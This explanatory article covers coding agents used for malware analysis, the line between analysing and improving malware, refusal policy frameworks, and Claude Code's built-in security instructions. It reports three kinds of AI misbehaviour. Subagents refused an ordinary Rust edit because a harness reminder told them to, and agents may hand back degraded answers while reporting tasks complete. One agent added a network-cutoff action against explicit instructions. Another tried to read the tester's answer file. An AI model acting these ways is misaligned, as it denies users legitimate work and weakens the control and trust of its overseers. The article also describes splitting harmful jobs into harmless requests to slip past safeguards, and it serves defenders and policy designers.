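# Coding agent refusals in malware analysis and reverse engineering

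## How malware analysts use coding agents

Malware analysis means finding out what a malicious program does and how to recognise it on other machines. The analyst starts with a sample, a file of real or suspected malware, and usually has only the compiled program, without its source code. Most of the methods come from reverse engineering, which is working out how a program functions from its compiled form. *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (Radey, West and Fawaz, 2026) divides these methods into static analysis, which means examining a program without running it, and dynamic analysis, which means observing it as it runs. Modern security researchers often combine the two.

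Analysts now give much of this work to coding agents. A coding agent is a language model running inside a program that Anthropic, which makes the model Claude and the coding agent Claude Code, calls the harness. The harness gives the model standing instructions, file access and tools such as a command line. It also checks permissions and runs the loop in which the model takes an action, reads the result and chooses the next one. This use of coding agents has spread well beyond specialists. InfoQ's *Reverse Engineer Anything Project Brings AI Agents to Binary Analysis* (2026) describes an open-source project with over 200,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub that connects Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to the main reverse-engineering tools.

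Coding agents sometimes refuse malware analysts' requests because AI companies train their models not to help people write malware, and much of the analysis looks like writing it. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, point out that a defender who asks how a malicious program maintains its access to a machine uses the same words as an attacker would. It can be hard to tell from a request alone whether it amounts to analysing malware or improving it.

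### One sample, stage by stage

In *Threat Hunting to Detection Engineering, Part 2*, Luft (2026) had Claude Code analyze a random file from Malware Bazaar, a public collection of malware samples, and produce tested detection rules. Luft co-founded LimaCharlie, which sells security monitoring tools, so the account is partly an advertisement, but it is unusually complete and includes the agent's mistakes.

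Work on a sample begins with triage. The agent receives an unknown file, normally in a password-protected archive, and identifies its type, gives a provisional verdict and lists leads to investigate. It computes the file's hash (a short fingerprint that identifies that exact file), lists the system functions the program calls and extracts any readable text. Luft's sample was a 15.5 MB self-extracting Windows archive that silently drops four files and launches three of them. The agent judged it malicious with high confidence.

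The next step is unpacking, in which the analyst tries to recover the original program from a packed file. Malware authors often use a packer to compress or encrypt a program so that a scanner can read little more than the wrapper. Claude Code opened Luft's archive and found two short scripts and two programs. One program decompressed to 883 MB, about 840 MB of which was padding, added because many scanners skip very large files. The other contained an encrypted block that it decodes only while running. The agent located the block and identified the type of encryption from the surrounding code.

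Deobfuscation turns code that its author made confusing on purpose back into code a person can read. In *Analyzing an Obfuscated AutoIt Info-Stealer*, Lenny Zeltser, who created the free Linux malware analysis toolkit REMnux, gave an agent a program built to log keystrokes, capture screenshots and harvest card numbers. The program's launch script built its commands from single characters stored under meaningless names. The agent resolved more than 50 of these substitutions and found that the script joined fragments from several files into a new program. It then wrote Python code to join them the same way in the lab, which produced the real payload, a 1.1 MB program that would normally exist only briefly on a victim's disk. Out of context, this decisive step is writing code that assembles working malware. The session took about 30 tool calls and about eight minutes.

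Unpacked malware is often still machine code. A decompiler such as Ghidra or IDA reconstructs approximate source code from it, and the analyst or the agent then annotates the result. Lindsay Kaye of HUMAN Security told Zorz (2026), in *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope*, that compilation removes the author's comments and that decompilers cannot perfectly rebuild the original code. The agent therefore reads each function, infers its purpose, gives it a sensible name and corrects the data types. *LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering with Quantitative Readability Metrics* (2026) describes an agent that did this inside Ghidra and saved its changes to a project file that a person could open afterwards. The researchers steered the agent towards the raw machine instructions because a decompiler's errors can distort every later decision.

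Agents have become good at reconstructing source code from compiled malware. *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Intezer used agents to rebuild about 3,100 lines of source code for a backdoor that Cisco Talos attributes to the Turla group. A comparison tool scored the recompiled copy at 92.8% similarity to the original. The score measures only structure, and Intezer checked behaviour separately, function by function. Obfuscated or long programs are still harder to reconstruct. Radey and colleagues note that a model can take in only so much code at once, and that splitting a long program hides the connections between its parts. When reconstruction succeeds, the analyst has readable source code for a backdoor, which would also be useful to an attacker.

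Some malware behaviour appears only at run time, so analysts run the sample in an analysis sandbox, an isolated machine that records the processes the sample starts, the files it writes and the connections it opens. Luft had the agent build the sandbox too, which took around 30 minutes. The agent set up a rented Windows server with no inbound connections, no stored cloud credentials and no route to private networks. It left outbound internet access open so that Luft could observe any command-and-control (C2) traffic, which attackers use to direct infected machines. It then copied the live malware to the server and ran it.

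The agent extracts indicators of compromise from the code and the run-time record. These are traces that other defenders can use to recognise the same infection. Luft's list contained the hashes of five files, a web address and its domain, and a set of four file names that appear together in one folder. The agent sometimes makes errors at this step, and *AI-Assisted Malware Analysis Tips* (Zeltser, 2026) advises checking that each indicator came from the sample and not from the banner or help text of an analysis tool.

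Indicators then become a detection rule, a written pattern that flags matching files or behaviour. YARA is the common format for files. As VirusTotal's *Getting started* explains, a rule combines a set of text or byte patterns with a true-or-false condition, for instance that a file must contain two particular phrases. Luft's agent wrote eight rules in LimaCharlie's own format, which matches events on a monitored machine. It wrote them from static analysis alone, before the sample had ever run, and four of the eight failed to fire on the first run:

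- One searched a command line for a web address that was actually inside a script.
- One exempted the whole Windows folder, and the malware was running from a subfolder of it.
- One relied on a data field that does not exist.
- One was correct, but the test server had no web browser, so the sample never looked up the domain that the rule watches for.

The agent rewrote the three faulty rules, reset the machine and ran the sample again. All eight rules fired, the last only after a manual lookup of the domain. The exercise took roughly 90 minutes and cost $0.36 in cloud fees, not counting the Claude subscription. The rules have passed a test only against the sample they came from, and Luft leaves checking for false alarms on ordinary machines as a next step.

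The last step is to report the findings to colleagues, managers or customers. In *Threat hunting to detection engineering*, Botelho (2026) had Claude Code produce an executive summary, a detailed analysis and diagrams. Botelho also tested the agent's judgement on a folder of renamed files, two of them live malware and the others harmless, including an obfuscated program that only sent a network ping. The agent sorted them correctly, although on an earlier attempt it had tried to read Botelho's answer file. Botelho calls this basic static analysis and expects many obfuscation methods to defeat it. In Zeltser's division of labour, the agent may plan the work, run the tools and interpret their output, but the analyst always verifies the findings and is responsible for the conclusions.

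### How an agent reaches the tools

A coding agent calls tools itself, whereas an analyst using an ordinary chatbot runs them by hand and pastes the output into a chat window. The simplest way for an agent to call a tool is through the command line. Botelho put Claude Code in a plain Linux container, where it found which standard utilities were available and used them.

Agents can also write scripts that control a larger program. *Malware analysis with Claude Code and idalib*, a tutorial from Hex-Rays, the company that makes IDA, uses idalib, a component that lets a script run IDA without opening its window. The user types a request in plain language, and Claude Code installs IDA, downloads the sample and writes a Python script that opens the file, waits for IDA's automatic analysis and prints the results. The sample is a small teaching file with eight functions. Its text includes a C2 address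 and the name of a mutex, a marker the malware uses to avoid infecting the same machine twice, and it imports functions for network connections. Hex-Rays concludes from these that the file is a classic backdoor. The padded program in Luft's sample had no C2 address in plain text, so the tutorial shows how the process works better than it shows how hard real cases are.

A tool server gives the model a set of operations it can call directly. Most of these servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI assistants to outside tools. Hex-Rays' *Agentic IDA with idalib* describes the company's own server, which can attach to the IDA session an analyst has open or start one in the background. When an agent works in an open session, the names and comments it adds show up in the analyst's window, according to *Claude Code skills for IDA*, a discussion on the Hex-Rays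 forum.

Zeltser's *Using AI Agents to Analyze Malware on REMnux* describes the REMnux tool server, which connects an agent to more than 200 tools and adds guidance that a bare command line lacks. The server selects tools to suit the file type, and a single call runs about 16 of them on a Windows program. Many analysis tools exit with what looks like an error code when they have found something, and the server interprets those codes correctly. It also attaches notes that some suspicious-looking features are common in harmless software, to keep the agent from reaching a verdict too quickly. REMnux's *Use Artificial Intelligence* lists other servers for Ghidra, the disassembler radare2, the debugger x64dbg, and logs of program activity on Windows.

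In Zeltser's set-up the sample stays in the lab, but unless the analyst runs a model locally, the AI provider receives text extracted from the malware and summaries of the analysis along with the analyst's question. An agent may also pass part of a job to a subagent, a second model session. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains that a subagent works in its own context, under its own instructions, and returns only a summary. A subagent asked to explain one malicious function may therefore not be told why the analyst wants the explanation.

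### A live session in May 2026

*Analyzing real malware with Claude Code and LimaCharlie* (Ballmer, 2026) summarises a workshop in which Botelho, an engineer at LimaCharlie, let Claude Code do most of the work of analysing a live sample from Malware Bazaar. The agent first examined the file without running it. It found download addresses, checks for debuggers and mechanisms for surviving a restart, and it measured the file's entropy, a measure of randomness that can indicate packing. It then ran three standard tools: Capa, which recognises capabilities in code; Detect-It-Easy, which identifies packers and compilers; and FLOSS, which recovers hidden text. It used their output to compile a threat summary that mapped the sample's behaviour to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.

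Using that summary, Claude Code wrote rules to detect C2 connections, Windows registry changes that keep malware installed, PowerShell use and process behaviour. The malware ran on a Windows virtual machine that Botelho's team had ready with LimaCharlie's sensors. The agent then worked out which rules had fired, which had not, and what the run added to the static analysis.

Ballmer reports that work that used to take hours can take 30 to 45 minutes, particularly for unpacked, unencrypted samples, which are easier to analyze. This figure is a vendor's estimate from a demonstration, not based on measurements over many samples. The agent also gave one rule an action that cuts the affected machine off from the network, after Botelho had explicitly told it not to. In production, a false alarm from such a rule could disconnect a working computer. Ballmer calls human checking of the output non-negotiable.

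Neither Ballmer nor Luft mentions a refusal, although Claude Code handled and helped to run live malware in both accounts. Other analysts have encountered refusals. Zeltser's tips include advice for when AI safeguards halt the agent, such as joining the provider's programme for researchers.

### Forms of refusal

An outright denial is only the most visible kind of refusal. Campbell and colleagues sort refusals into three forms:

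- A hard refusal denies the request and offers nothing else: "I can't help with that."
- A soft refusal explains or deflects: "I'd recommend consulting a professional."
- Degraded assistance looks like an answer but leaves out the usable detail. An analyst who asks for a YARA rule for a particular sample might be told that "good rules combine several distinctive patterns", and get no rule.

Degraded answers are the hardest to notice, especially when an agent is working alone. A person who gets a refusal can rephrase the request or do the step by hand, but Campbell and colleagues warn that an autonomous agent may fail silently and report the task as complete. Any of these responses to a legitimate request is an over-refusal.

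Four parts of an AI product can stop a request: the trained model, the instructions built into the harness, a classifier (a separate automated check) and the access level of the user's account.

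## Where analysing malware ends and improving it begins

Whichever part of the product decides whether to refuse has to distinguish analysing malware from improving it. Improving malware means changing or extending malicious code so that it works better, spreads further or is harder to detect. Claude Code's built-in instructions allow the model to analyse malware but not to "improve or augment" it. In practice the two overlap, because a normal analysis can produce readable source code, an unwrapped payload or a working C2 server, and an attacker could use any of them. Often only the follow-up request shows whether the user is analysing the malware or improving it.

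### Deobfuscation

*Beating XLoader at Speed* (Bukhteyev, 2025) describes a malware family whose code is decrypted only at run time and is protected by several layers of encryption with different keys. XLoader also hides its real C2 domains among dozens of fakes, so defenders cannot tell which domains to block until someone has removed the encryption. New versions come out faster than researchers can analyse them. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) reports that older tools that apply fixed rules fail on unfamiliar obfuscation, and that language models handle it better. A model the researchers trained for the task was best at removing junk code and anti-analysis tricks while preserving the program's logic.

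Deobfuscated code is of little use to the malware's author, who wrote the clear version. It is more useful to a different criminal who has obtained the sample, because it shows how someone else's techniques work. Asking the agent to obfuscate the code again in a new way crosses into improvement, because the output would be harder to detect than the original. A request to explain why a scanner missed the original is still analysis, even though the answer would also interest an attacker.

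### Unpacking

Defenders' usual unpacking tools fail on unfamiliar packers. *Building a last-resort unpacker with AI* (Álvarez and Středa, 2026) describes an experiment at the security company Gen Digital for such cases. Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the disassembled sample, finds the function that decrypts the hidden program and rewrites it in Python. Because the model might make a mistake, or the sample might contain text meant to manipulate it, a separate check rejects any script that uses operations outside a short permitted list. The script then runs in a read-only environment with limited network access.

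Álvarez and Středa also outline a more cautious design, in which the model only identifies where the unpacking code starts and ends, and an emulator runs that part of the sample. This gives the model less opportunity to invent code, but it produces no script that the company could reuse on similar files.

An unpacking script can remove malware's wrapper but not create one, so it is of little use to an attacker. The payload it extracts is more useful, because someone could put it in a new wrapper. Asking a coding agent to write that wrapper, or to make changes that would stop the unpacking script from working, is asking it to improve the malware.

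Repairing a damaged sample is harder to classify as analysis or improvement. The Hacker News' *Windows RAT Evades Detection* (2025) describes how researchers at the security company Fortinet could not obtain the malware file and had only a copy of its memory from an infected machine. The headers that Windows needs to load a program were corrupted. The researchers reproduced the victim's environment in their lab and got the malware working after "multiple trials, errors, and repeated fixes", which let them watch it decrypt its C2 domain.

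It makes more sense to compare repaired malware with what it could already do in the wild than with the broken copy, which any successful repair would improve. This program had already run on the victim's machine for several weeks, and the repair gave it no ability it had lacked there, so by this test the repair was not an improvement. The same help with an unfinished or faulty build that had never worked would be an improvement, because the repaired version would be more capable than anything in circulation.

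### Annotating decompiled code

Analysts need annotations to follow what a program does. An attacker could learn from the same notes but would still have a lot of work to do. Cleaned-up code that compiles, like the code Intezer's researchers produced when they rebuilt the Turla backdoor, is more useful to an attacker because it is far easier to alter than the original binary.

Defenders have good reason to want reconstructed code that compiles, because compiling it helps to show whether the reconstruction is right. In *LLM4CodeRE*, Jelodar, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a model on malware and, as one measure of its quality, compiled the source code it recovered and ran it in a sandbox under time and memory limits. On one test collection, 86% of the programs from their best version compiled and ran, compared with 15% for the general-purpose model DeepSeek.

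Compiling does not establish that decompiled code behaves like the original. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (2026) treats compiling as a precondition for running the code. *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* (2026) counts a program as recompilable if a model can get it to build within 50 rounds of repair, so the model may have written much of the final code.

A ban on output that compiles would take away a useful check on a reconstruction, and a faithful reconstruction does nothing that the sample did not already do. Improvement begins when someone adds a feature, ports the malware to another operating system or fixes a bug. Suppose an analyst finds that some ransomware handles its encryption keys carelessly. Explaining the flaw may help victims recover their files, but correcting the key routine would help only the people extorting them.

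### Writing detection rules

Detection rules are the most plainly defensive of the five tasks, and defenders can test them on files they already know to be malicious or benign. *Trident* (2026) describes a system in which Gemini wrote 13,998 rules from the behaviour of 4,307 malware samples. When the researchers checked one of these rules, it wrongly flagged 158 of 7,006 samples, a false-positive rate of 2.3%. An attacker who reads a rule learns which features defenders look for, but this is true of every published rule. An agent starts improving the malware if it agrees to a follow-up request to change the sample until the rule no longer detects it.

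Detection engineers sometimes have a legitimate reason to ask for something very similar. A rule that has passed a test against only its own sample, like Luft's, may miss the malware's next version. An obvious way to check is to make some variants and see whether the rule catches them.

Some kinds of testing do not require malware. *Aray* (Valente, Júnior and colleagues, 2026) takes a YARA rule and builds a file that matches it without reproducing the malware's behaviour. A model may simplify the rule, but conventional code assembles the file. The system could handle 406 of 416 public rules, and all 406 resulting files matched the original rule. The team had repaired two failures that it found using the same rules, so results on new rules could be worse. Testers can use such a file to check that a scanner has loaded the rule and that an alert reaches the right people, but not to check whether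 the rule would catch a modified version of the malware, because the file contains exactly the patterns that the rule requires.

Real variants differ in how dangerous they are. Hasui, Matsugaya and colleagues (2026) made one for *LLM-assisted Generation of Pseudo-C2 Servers for IoT Malware Dynamic Analysis* by editing the public source code of Mirai, which infects routers, cameras and similar devices and uses them to flood targets with traffic. To test whether Claude was reading the program or remembering published accounts of it, they changed its C2 address, its encryption key and the numbers that identify its commands. These changes added no new capabilities. A detection rule that relied on the old values would have missed the variant, but the team did not choose the edits to evade detection.

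When an engineer tests a detection rule by selecting malware variants that it misses, the result is malware that is harder to detect, whatever the purpose of the test. The engineer learns where the rule is weak, but also has working malware that would be valuable to a criminal. The engineer could learn much of the same thing more safely by asking the model which of the rule's patterns a malware author could most easily change, and then basing the rule on other patterns.

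### Sandbox tooling

An analysis sandbox is useful only if the sample behaves in it as it would on a victim's machine. Much malware checks for signs of a sandbox and quits if it finds any. Expert analysts get past these checks by hand. *A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion* (Sui, Noureddine and colleagues, 2026) describes ABLE, a system that automates this work. A model reads the record of instructions leading up to the program's exit and writes a YARA rule that matches the check. When the rule matches during a later run, the sandbox's debugger skips the check or changes its result. If this fails or crashes the program, the model gets the debugger's log and tries again, for up to three rounds.

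The team counted a success only if the rule matched and the sample then showed behaviour it had not shown before. Four small open-weight models with four prompting strategies together succeeded on 264 of 334 samples (79%), but the best single combination of model and strategy succeeded on only 92.

This technique defeats the malware's defence against analysts, though the word "bypass" makes it sound like an attacker's method. Sui and colleagues point out in their ethics statement that the rules work only inside a sandbox with a debugger, and that they reveal behaviour the malware already had.

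Whether disabling a check counts as analysis or improvement can depend on the form of the output. StealC, an information stealer that its developers offer to other criminals as a service, contains a licence check that shuts the program down after a fixed date. An analyst with an old sample must get past the check to see what the malware does. Skipping the check in a debugger leaves the file unchanged, so the sample still expires everywhere else. Cutting the check out of the file would produce pirated malware that anyone could run indefinitely. Both outputs satisfy a request to disable the licence check, but only the altered file improves the malware. The clearest case of improvement is a request to strengthen a check instead, by making the malware better at recognising sandboxes.

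Other samples do nothing in the lab because they wait for orders from a C2 server that is gone. Attackers tend to take these servers down quickly. Hasui and colleagues had Claude Code document Mirai's communication protocol from its decompiled code in Ghidra, and all 20 items they checked were correct. Claude Code then used that description to write a stand-in server in Python. On a closed network of three virtual machines, the server got an unmodified sample to run seven of its ten attack types in full. Two others needed a domain name server or a web server, which the network lacked, and one ran only in part. The server that Claude Code wrote for the edited variant checked that it was running in an isolated environment. Claude's safeguards did not interrupt the work.

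Hasui and colleagues call their output "attack infrastructure", which is fair, because the server sends real attack commands to real malware. Criminals want this kind of help. Trend Micro describes one who had Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, move a C2 operation to a new machine. The agent launched the server, then diagnosed and fixed the errors that appeared. A stand-in server for Mirai gives attackers very little, since Mirai's source code leaked in 2016, but one for malware whose server code has never leaked would give them more. The clearest sign that a request has gone beyond analysis is that it would take the server out of the lab, by hosting it on the public internet, hiding it, or having it manage machines that belong to other people.

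### Topic, stated intent or technical content

A provider could draw the line by topic, refusing anything that concerns malware. This rule is simple, and a cover story can't get around it, but it would also block all five tasks, including writing detection rules. If the rule relies on alarming vocabulary, it will also block harmless requests and allow harmful ones. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Segal, Linder and colleagues (2026) report that three frontier models refused a request, which mentioned reverse engineering and obfuscated code, to harvest user posts from a website. The same models complied with a request to collect files of passwords from a cloud account and erase the logs.

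Stated intent is a more generous criterion, because an analyst who explains the job can get help, but an attacker can give the same explanation. Jones, Dziemian and colleagues argue in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) that an agent cannot reliably verify a claim of authorisation, and that refusing everyone without proof would make it useless to security professionals. They suggest that the agent inspect the target first, then weigh what it has verified together with the stated intent. The agent would always refuse to attack government, healthcare, power and transport systems, always help with obvious practice targets, and decide other cases by context.

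Jones and colleagues limit their proposal to attacks on websites, and it only partly applies to malware. The surroundings can show whether a C2 server will run on a closed network or a public one. They show much less about a sample on an isolated machine, because malware authors also test their work on such machines.

The remaining option is to judge the technical content of the output by what it would do, no matter who used it. Most of the hard cases above were decided this way. Skipping StealC's licence check in a debugger and removing it from the file involve the same topic, and the analyst could give the same reason for either.

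### Irregular's framework

In a paper that the AI security company Irregular published in February 2026, Segal and colleagues turn this idea into a method for writing refusal policies. Their main example is a pair of nearly identical requests for an agent to use supplied cloud credentials to find files whose names suggest passwords or keys, download them, and clear the past day's access logs. Three frontier models refused the version with an openly malicious preamble and complied with the other.

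Segal and colleagues regard this as an inconsistency, and the compliance does look like a mistake. The refusal is easier to defend. A claim of good intent costs nothing and proves little, but hardly anyone announces a crime by accident, so a policy could sensibly ignore reassurances and still take a confession seriously. The framework sets both aside and rates a request on five parameters:

- Offensive Action Contribution is the share of an attack that the model would carry out if it complied fully. Segal and colleagues illustrate it with one growing request: check some code for syntax errors, scan it for vulnerabilities, write an exploit for them, then find targets and attack them.
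- Offensive Risk is the harm that could follow if the user did have bad intentions. It takes in likelihood, severity, how far the harm could spread, whether anyone could reverse it and how soon defenders would notice.
- Technical Complexity is the level of expertise in the response, from that of a complete novice to that of someone with ten or more years in security. The user's own skill does not count.
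- Defensive Benefit is how much the response could strengthen the user's or their organisation's security. A simulated attack can score well here if it tests a defence.
- Expected Frequency for Legitimate Users is how often honest users make such a request. Rarity is only a weak sign of malice, since plenty of honest work is rare.

The paper divides each parameter into four or five categories, while Irregular's shorter account, *Same Request, Different Outcome*, uses only three: low, moderate and high. The cloud request scores poorly on both scales. Experts rated its contribution meaningful, its risk moderate, its complexity low to moderate, its defensive benefit limited and its frequency in legitimate use low.

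The five ratings are used to compare two quantities. Offensive utility depends on how much the response raises an attacker's chance of success and how much harm a successful attack would do. Contribution and complexity together indicate how much that chance rises, because help matters most when the model does a large part of something the attacker could not have done alone. If a response could help with several attacks, a rater can average over them or take the worst.

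Defensive value combines benefit with frequency. Task complexity also counts, since help with a difficult task lets less experienced defenders do it. Segal and colleagues assess harm for each response but benefit across all users, because they reason that a few capable attackers cause a disproportionate share of the damage, while the benefit is spread over many ordinary defenders.

Segal and colleagues compare their classification with older ones, using two requests about how to make software start automatically, one on Cisco Meraki network equipment and one on Windows. MITRE ATT&CK puts both under the same technique, which malware uses to survive a restart. Segal and colleagues rate the Windows request as low-risk, common and simple enough for an apprentice, because many ordinary programs start this way and antivirus software watches for abuse. They rate the Cisco request as riskier, rarer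 and requiring an expert.

A policy is then a decision tree over the ratings. The strictest of three example trees allows a request only if its risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. The two looser trees use all five parameters, and one of them allows some moderate-risk requests in which the model does the main technical work. Segal and colleagues recommend none of the three and say the strictest would block many legitimate requests. In an example in their appendix, that tree refuses a request with low risk and moderate benefit, which the stated rule would allow, so it may be even stricter than described.

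The main practical obstacle is that people have to assign the ratings. Segal and colleagues relied on security experts and left automatic rating to future work. They present the result as organised expert judgement, not objective measurement. The raters disagreed, for instance, about how much expertise it takes to extract data from the file where a Windows network stores its passwords. Ratings of frequency depended so heavily on each expert's career that Segal and colleagues think real usage data should replace opinion.

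The framework also gives the same rating to writing code for a user and running it on the user's behalf. This is a serious omission for a coding agent, which can do both, and Segal and colleagues suggest adding the distinction as another parameter. The other limit they acknowledge is that the framework rates each request in isolation.

### Six requests about one loader

Most of the paper's examples concern cloud accounts, networks and web code, so it helps to try the method on a hypothetical loader, a small program that installs other malware. The loader arrives packed, checks for a sandbox, contacts a C2 server, and downloads and runs whatever the server sends.

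The strict policy in the table below is the stated rule, which allows only requests with low risk and at least moderate benefit. The looser policy is invented for this example. It allows all low-risk requests. It allows moderate-risk requests with at least moderate benefit, unless they are both rare and highly complex. It allows high-risk requests only if they have low contribution and high benefit. The ratings are also illustrative, and an expert panel might well change several of them.

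| Request | Contribution | Risk | Complexity | Benefit | Frequency | Strict | Looser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpack the loader and annotate its code | Low | Low | Moderate | Moderate | High | Allow | Allow |
| Write a YARA rule for it | Low | Low | Moderate | High | High | Allow | Allow |
| Skip its sandbox checks in the debugger | Low | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate | Allow | Allow |
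| Write a stand-in C2 server for a closed network | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Refuse | Allow |
| Make working variants that the YARA rule misses | Moderate | High | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Refuse | Refuse |
| Make its sandbox checks harder to fool | Moderate | High | High | Low | Low | Refuse | Refuse |

The policies differ only on the C2 server. An analyst whose sample is waiting for a dead server needs a replacement, but the code would also give an attacker a working component. A rater might call the risk low if they thought any competent programmer could write the server from the protocol, and then the strict policy would allow it too. If the request were for a public server that controls many machines, the risk would be higher and the benefit lower, and neither policy would allow it.

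Under both policies, the agent refuses to produce the variants, even though their defensive value gives them a moderate benefit. This result is uncomfortable because the engineer who wanted to test a rule has to go without them. Under a policy that gave more weight to benefit, the agent would accept the request, but it would also produce the same evasive files for anyone else who asked.

Small differences in the rule can also change the outcome. If the strict policy required high benefit, as the appendix example suggests, it would allow only the YARA rule and forbid even annotating the loader's code. The user's story doesn't affect the outcome, since adding "I am a malware analyst" to any of the six requests changes none of its ratings.

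### When a harmful job comes in harmless pieces

An attacker could get the improved loader without asking for it directly. They could request the annotated code, an explanation of the sandbox checks and a list of the features that the YARA rule matches, then make the final changes by hand. Each request would score low on contribution and risk, and even the strict policy might allow them all.

Segal and colleagues raise this objection themselves, using the example of GTG-1002, a largely AI-run espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. They argue that no single misjudged rating explains such a case, because requests that each look minor or administrative could add up to the decisive parts of an attack. Under the framework, raters consider the most serious attack that a request could plausibly serve. This helps a little, but a request can still be a small part of a large attack. They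 conclude that rating single requests is necessary but not sufficient.

The objection also applies to the other two criteria. Stated intent works less well than content, because an attacker can give each fragment its own innocent explanation or none at all. A ban on the whole topic would stop more of the fragments, but it would also stop malware analysis, and an attacker could still describe some fragments as ordinary programming. Split requests are therefore a strong reason to add some check across requests, but a weak reason to prefer topic or intent to content. Segal and colleagues mention several possibilities: analysing requests together, considering the history of an interaction, and restricting what an agent may do.

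Honest malware analysis also looks alarming when a session's requests are considered together. By the end of a thorough job, an agent may have produced a clean payload, readable source code, a way past the sandbox checks and a working C2 server. A monitor that added up the risk of each step would stop the most careful analysts first. It would be better to check whether the steps are leading towards a modified sample, since an analysis normally ends with a report and detection rules, while a development job ends with new malware.

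Coding agents complicate this further because they routinely pass parts of a job to subagents without the context. A safeguard that checks only the subagent's request can therefore refuse a harmless part or approve a harmful one. The parent session contains more of the evidence, including the original instructions and the files before and after the work.

Even a safeguard that reads the whole session can miss an attacker who spreads the pieces over several accounts or providers, or gives the most incriminating one to an open-weight model on a private machine. Sui and colleagues wrote their sandbox rules with models small enough to run on a single graphics card. But Hasui and colleagues turned to Claude after finding that the larger open models they tried first, including Llama 3 70B, made too many errors in reading Mirai's protocol. How much a refusal hinders such an attacker therefore depends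 on which piece the commercial model withholds and how well another model or the attacker's own skill can supply it.

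## Instructions built into the coding agent

A provider can write its policy on malware into the harness, as text the model reads along with every request. Anthropic publishes the built-in instructions for its consumer apps but not for Claude Code, as the software developer Willison notes in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026). Outsiders therefore rely on text extracted from the program. Piebald, a company that makes software for developers, lists this text for each release in *Claude Code System Prompts* (2026). By June 2026 the list had more than 500 entries, many of which Claude Code uses only in particular situations.

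The two texts that matter most for malware analysts are a general instruction about cybersecurity and a reminder that Claude Code used to attach to every file the agent read. The reminder caused refusals in projects unrelated to malware.

### How the text reaches the model

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness sends it the whole session again at each step. The session begins with the system prompt, which contains general rules, followed by the user's request and a growing record of the model's actions and their results. When the model's output calls for reading a file, the harness adds the file's contents to the record.

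The harness can also add its own text at that point. *Claude Code CLI System Prompt* contains a notice to the model that tool results and user messages may include system reminders, which the harness marks with a special tag. Most are housekeeping, such as a note that a file is empty. For version 2.1.114, from April 2026, Piebald also lists a text instructing Claude to treat these reminders as instructions from the harness. The model therefore has reason to give them more authority than anything else it finds in a file.

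A reminder attached to a file can carry extra weight because it comes right after the file's contents, just before the model's next decision. The system prompt appears only once, at the start, and in a long session many pages of code may separate it from that decision. The reminder is also repeated with each file, so an agent that has read five files has five copies in its context and may treat the repetition as emphasis.

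Subagents are especially susceptible to the reminder. Suppose a programmer spends an hour with an agent on an accounting program, and the agent then starts a subagent to rename a function in four files. The earlier conversation would have made it obvious that the work was harmless, but the subagent hasn't seen it and has only a short task description, the four files and four copies of the reminder.

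### The general cyber instruction

The cyber instruction is a paragraph of 98 tokens (words or parts of words). Its wording appears in *source dump of claude code*, an unofficial copy of the program's source code, and it divides requests into three groups:

- Claude should help with authorised security testing, defensive security, education and capture-the-flag contests, in which players attack practice systems.
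- Claude should refuse requests for destructive techniques, denial-of-service attacks, mass targeting, tampering with software that other people will install, and evading detection "for malicious purposes".
- Claude should help with dual-use tools only if there is "clear authorization context". The examples are C2 frameworks, credential testing and exploit development. Acceptable contexts include a penetration test (an attack that the system's owner has commissioned), a contest, security research and defensive work.

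According to a comment above the paragraph, Anthropic's Safeguards team is responsible for it and must review any changes. The comment also includes an instruction to Claude not to edit the file unless a user explicitly asks, presumably because Anthropic's engineers use Claude to work on Claude Code.

The instruction does not mention malware, so an analyst's request has to fit one of the broader descriptions. Deobfuscating a sample and writing a YARA rule are defensive security. A stand-in C2 server is closer to the dual-use tools, so the analyst should explain its purpose, and malware research is an acceptable one. The detection engineer who wants variants that a rule misses is asking for help evading detection, but could argue that the purpose is not malicious.

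All of this depends on context that the user supplies, so the instruction has the usual weakness of rules about stated intent.

The later instruction is still much better for analysts than the one Claude Code started with. Version 0.2.9, an early release, instructed the model to refuse to write or explain code that someone might use maliciously, even if the user said the purpose was educational. The model also had to refuse to work on files that seemed to involve malware, whether the user wanted to improve the malware or only to understand it.

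### The reminder on file reads

The reminder was 87 tokens long and followed the contents of each file the agent opened with its file-reading tool. It instructed the model to consider whether the file was malware. The model could and should analyse malware but had to refuse to "improve or augment the code".

The reminder is a good rule for handling samples. It lets the agent explain, annotate and report on malicious code, but forbids changes that would make the code more capable, whatever reason the user gives. It is also stricter about the detection engineer's variants than the cyber instruction, which may allow them for a defensive purpose.

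The ban is flawed because it doesn't state when it applies. It lacks a phrase such as "if the file is malware", and the harness attached it to every file. Read literally, it forbade the agent to improve any code it had opened, even code it had judged harmless. "The code" presumably means code that the model has just recognised as malware, and most people would read it that way.

A short condition can make clear when a ban stops applying. For example, Willison (2026) quotes a line from the instructions for OpenAI's Codex that forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

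The reminder was also poorly targeted, because most copies went to programmers who had no malware. A coding agent's file-reading tool mostly opens ordinary source code, while compiled samples go through a decompiler or other analysis tools.

### Issue #49363

Anthropic released version 2.1.111 of Claude Code on 16 April 2026, according to its *Changelog* (2026). In issue #49363 on GitHub, a user of that version reported that subagents were refusing to edit an ordinary Rust project. The user had run five subagents in parallel on one set of changes. Three refused and two finished the work.

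According to the blog rentierdigital.xyz, which recounts the issue, all five had the same model, harness and prompt. When the parent agent asked one of them why it had stopped, it answered, "Harness-level system reminders take precedence over user instructions in my operational rules." This explanation fits the text that Claude Code had given it, though models do not always explain their own behaviour accurately. The harness had labelled the reminder as its own instruction, and the reminder's ban conflicted with the user's request.

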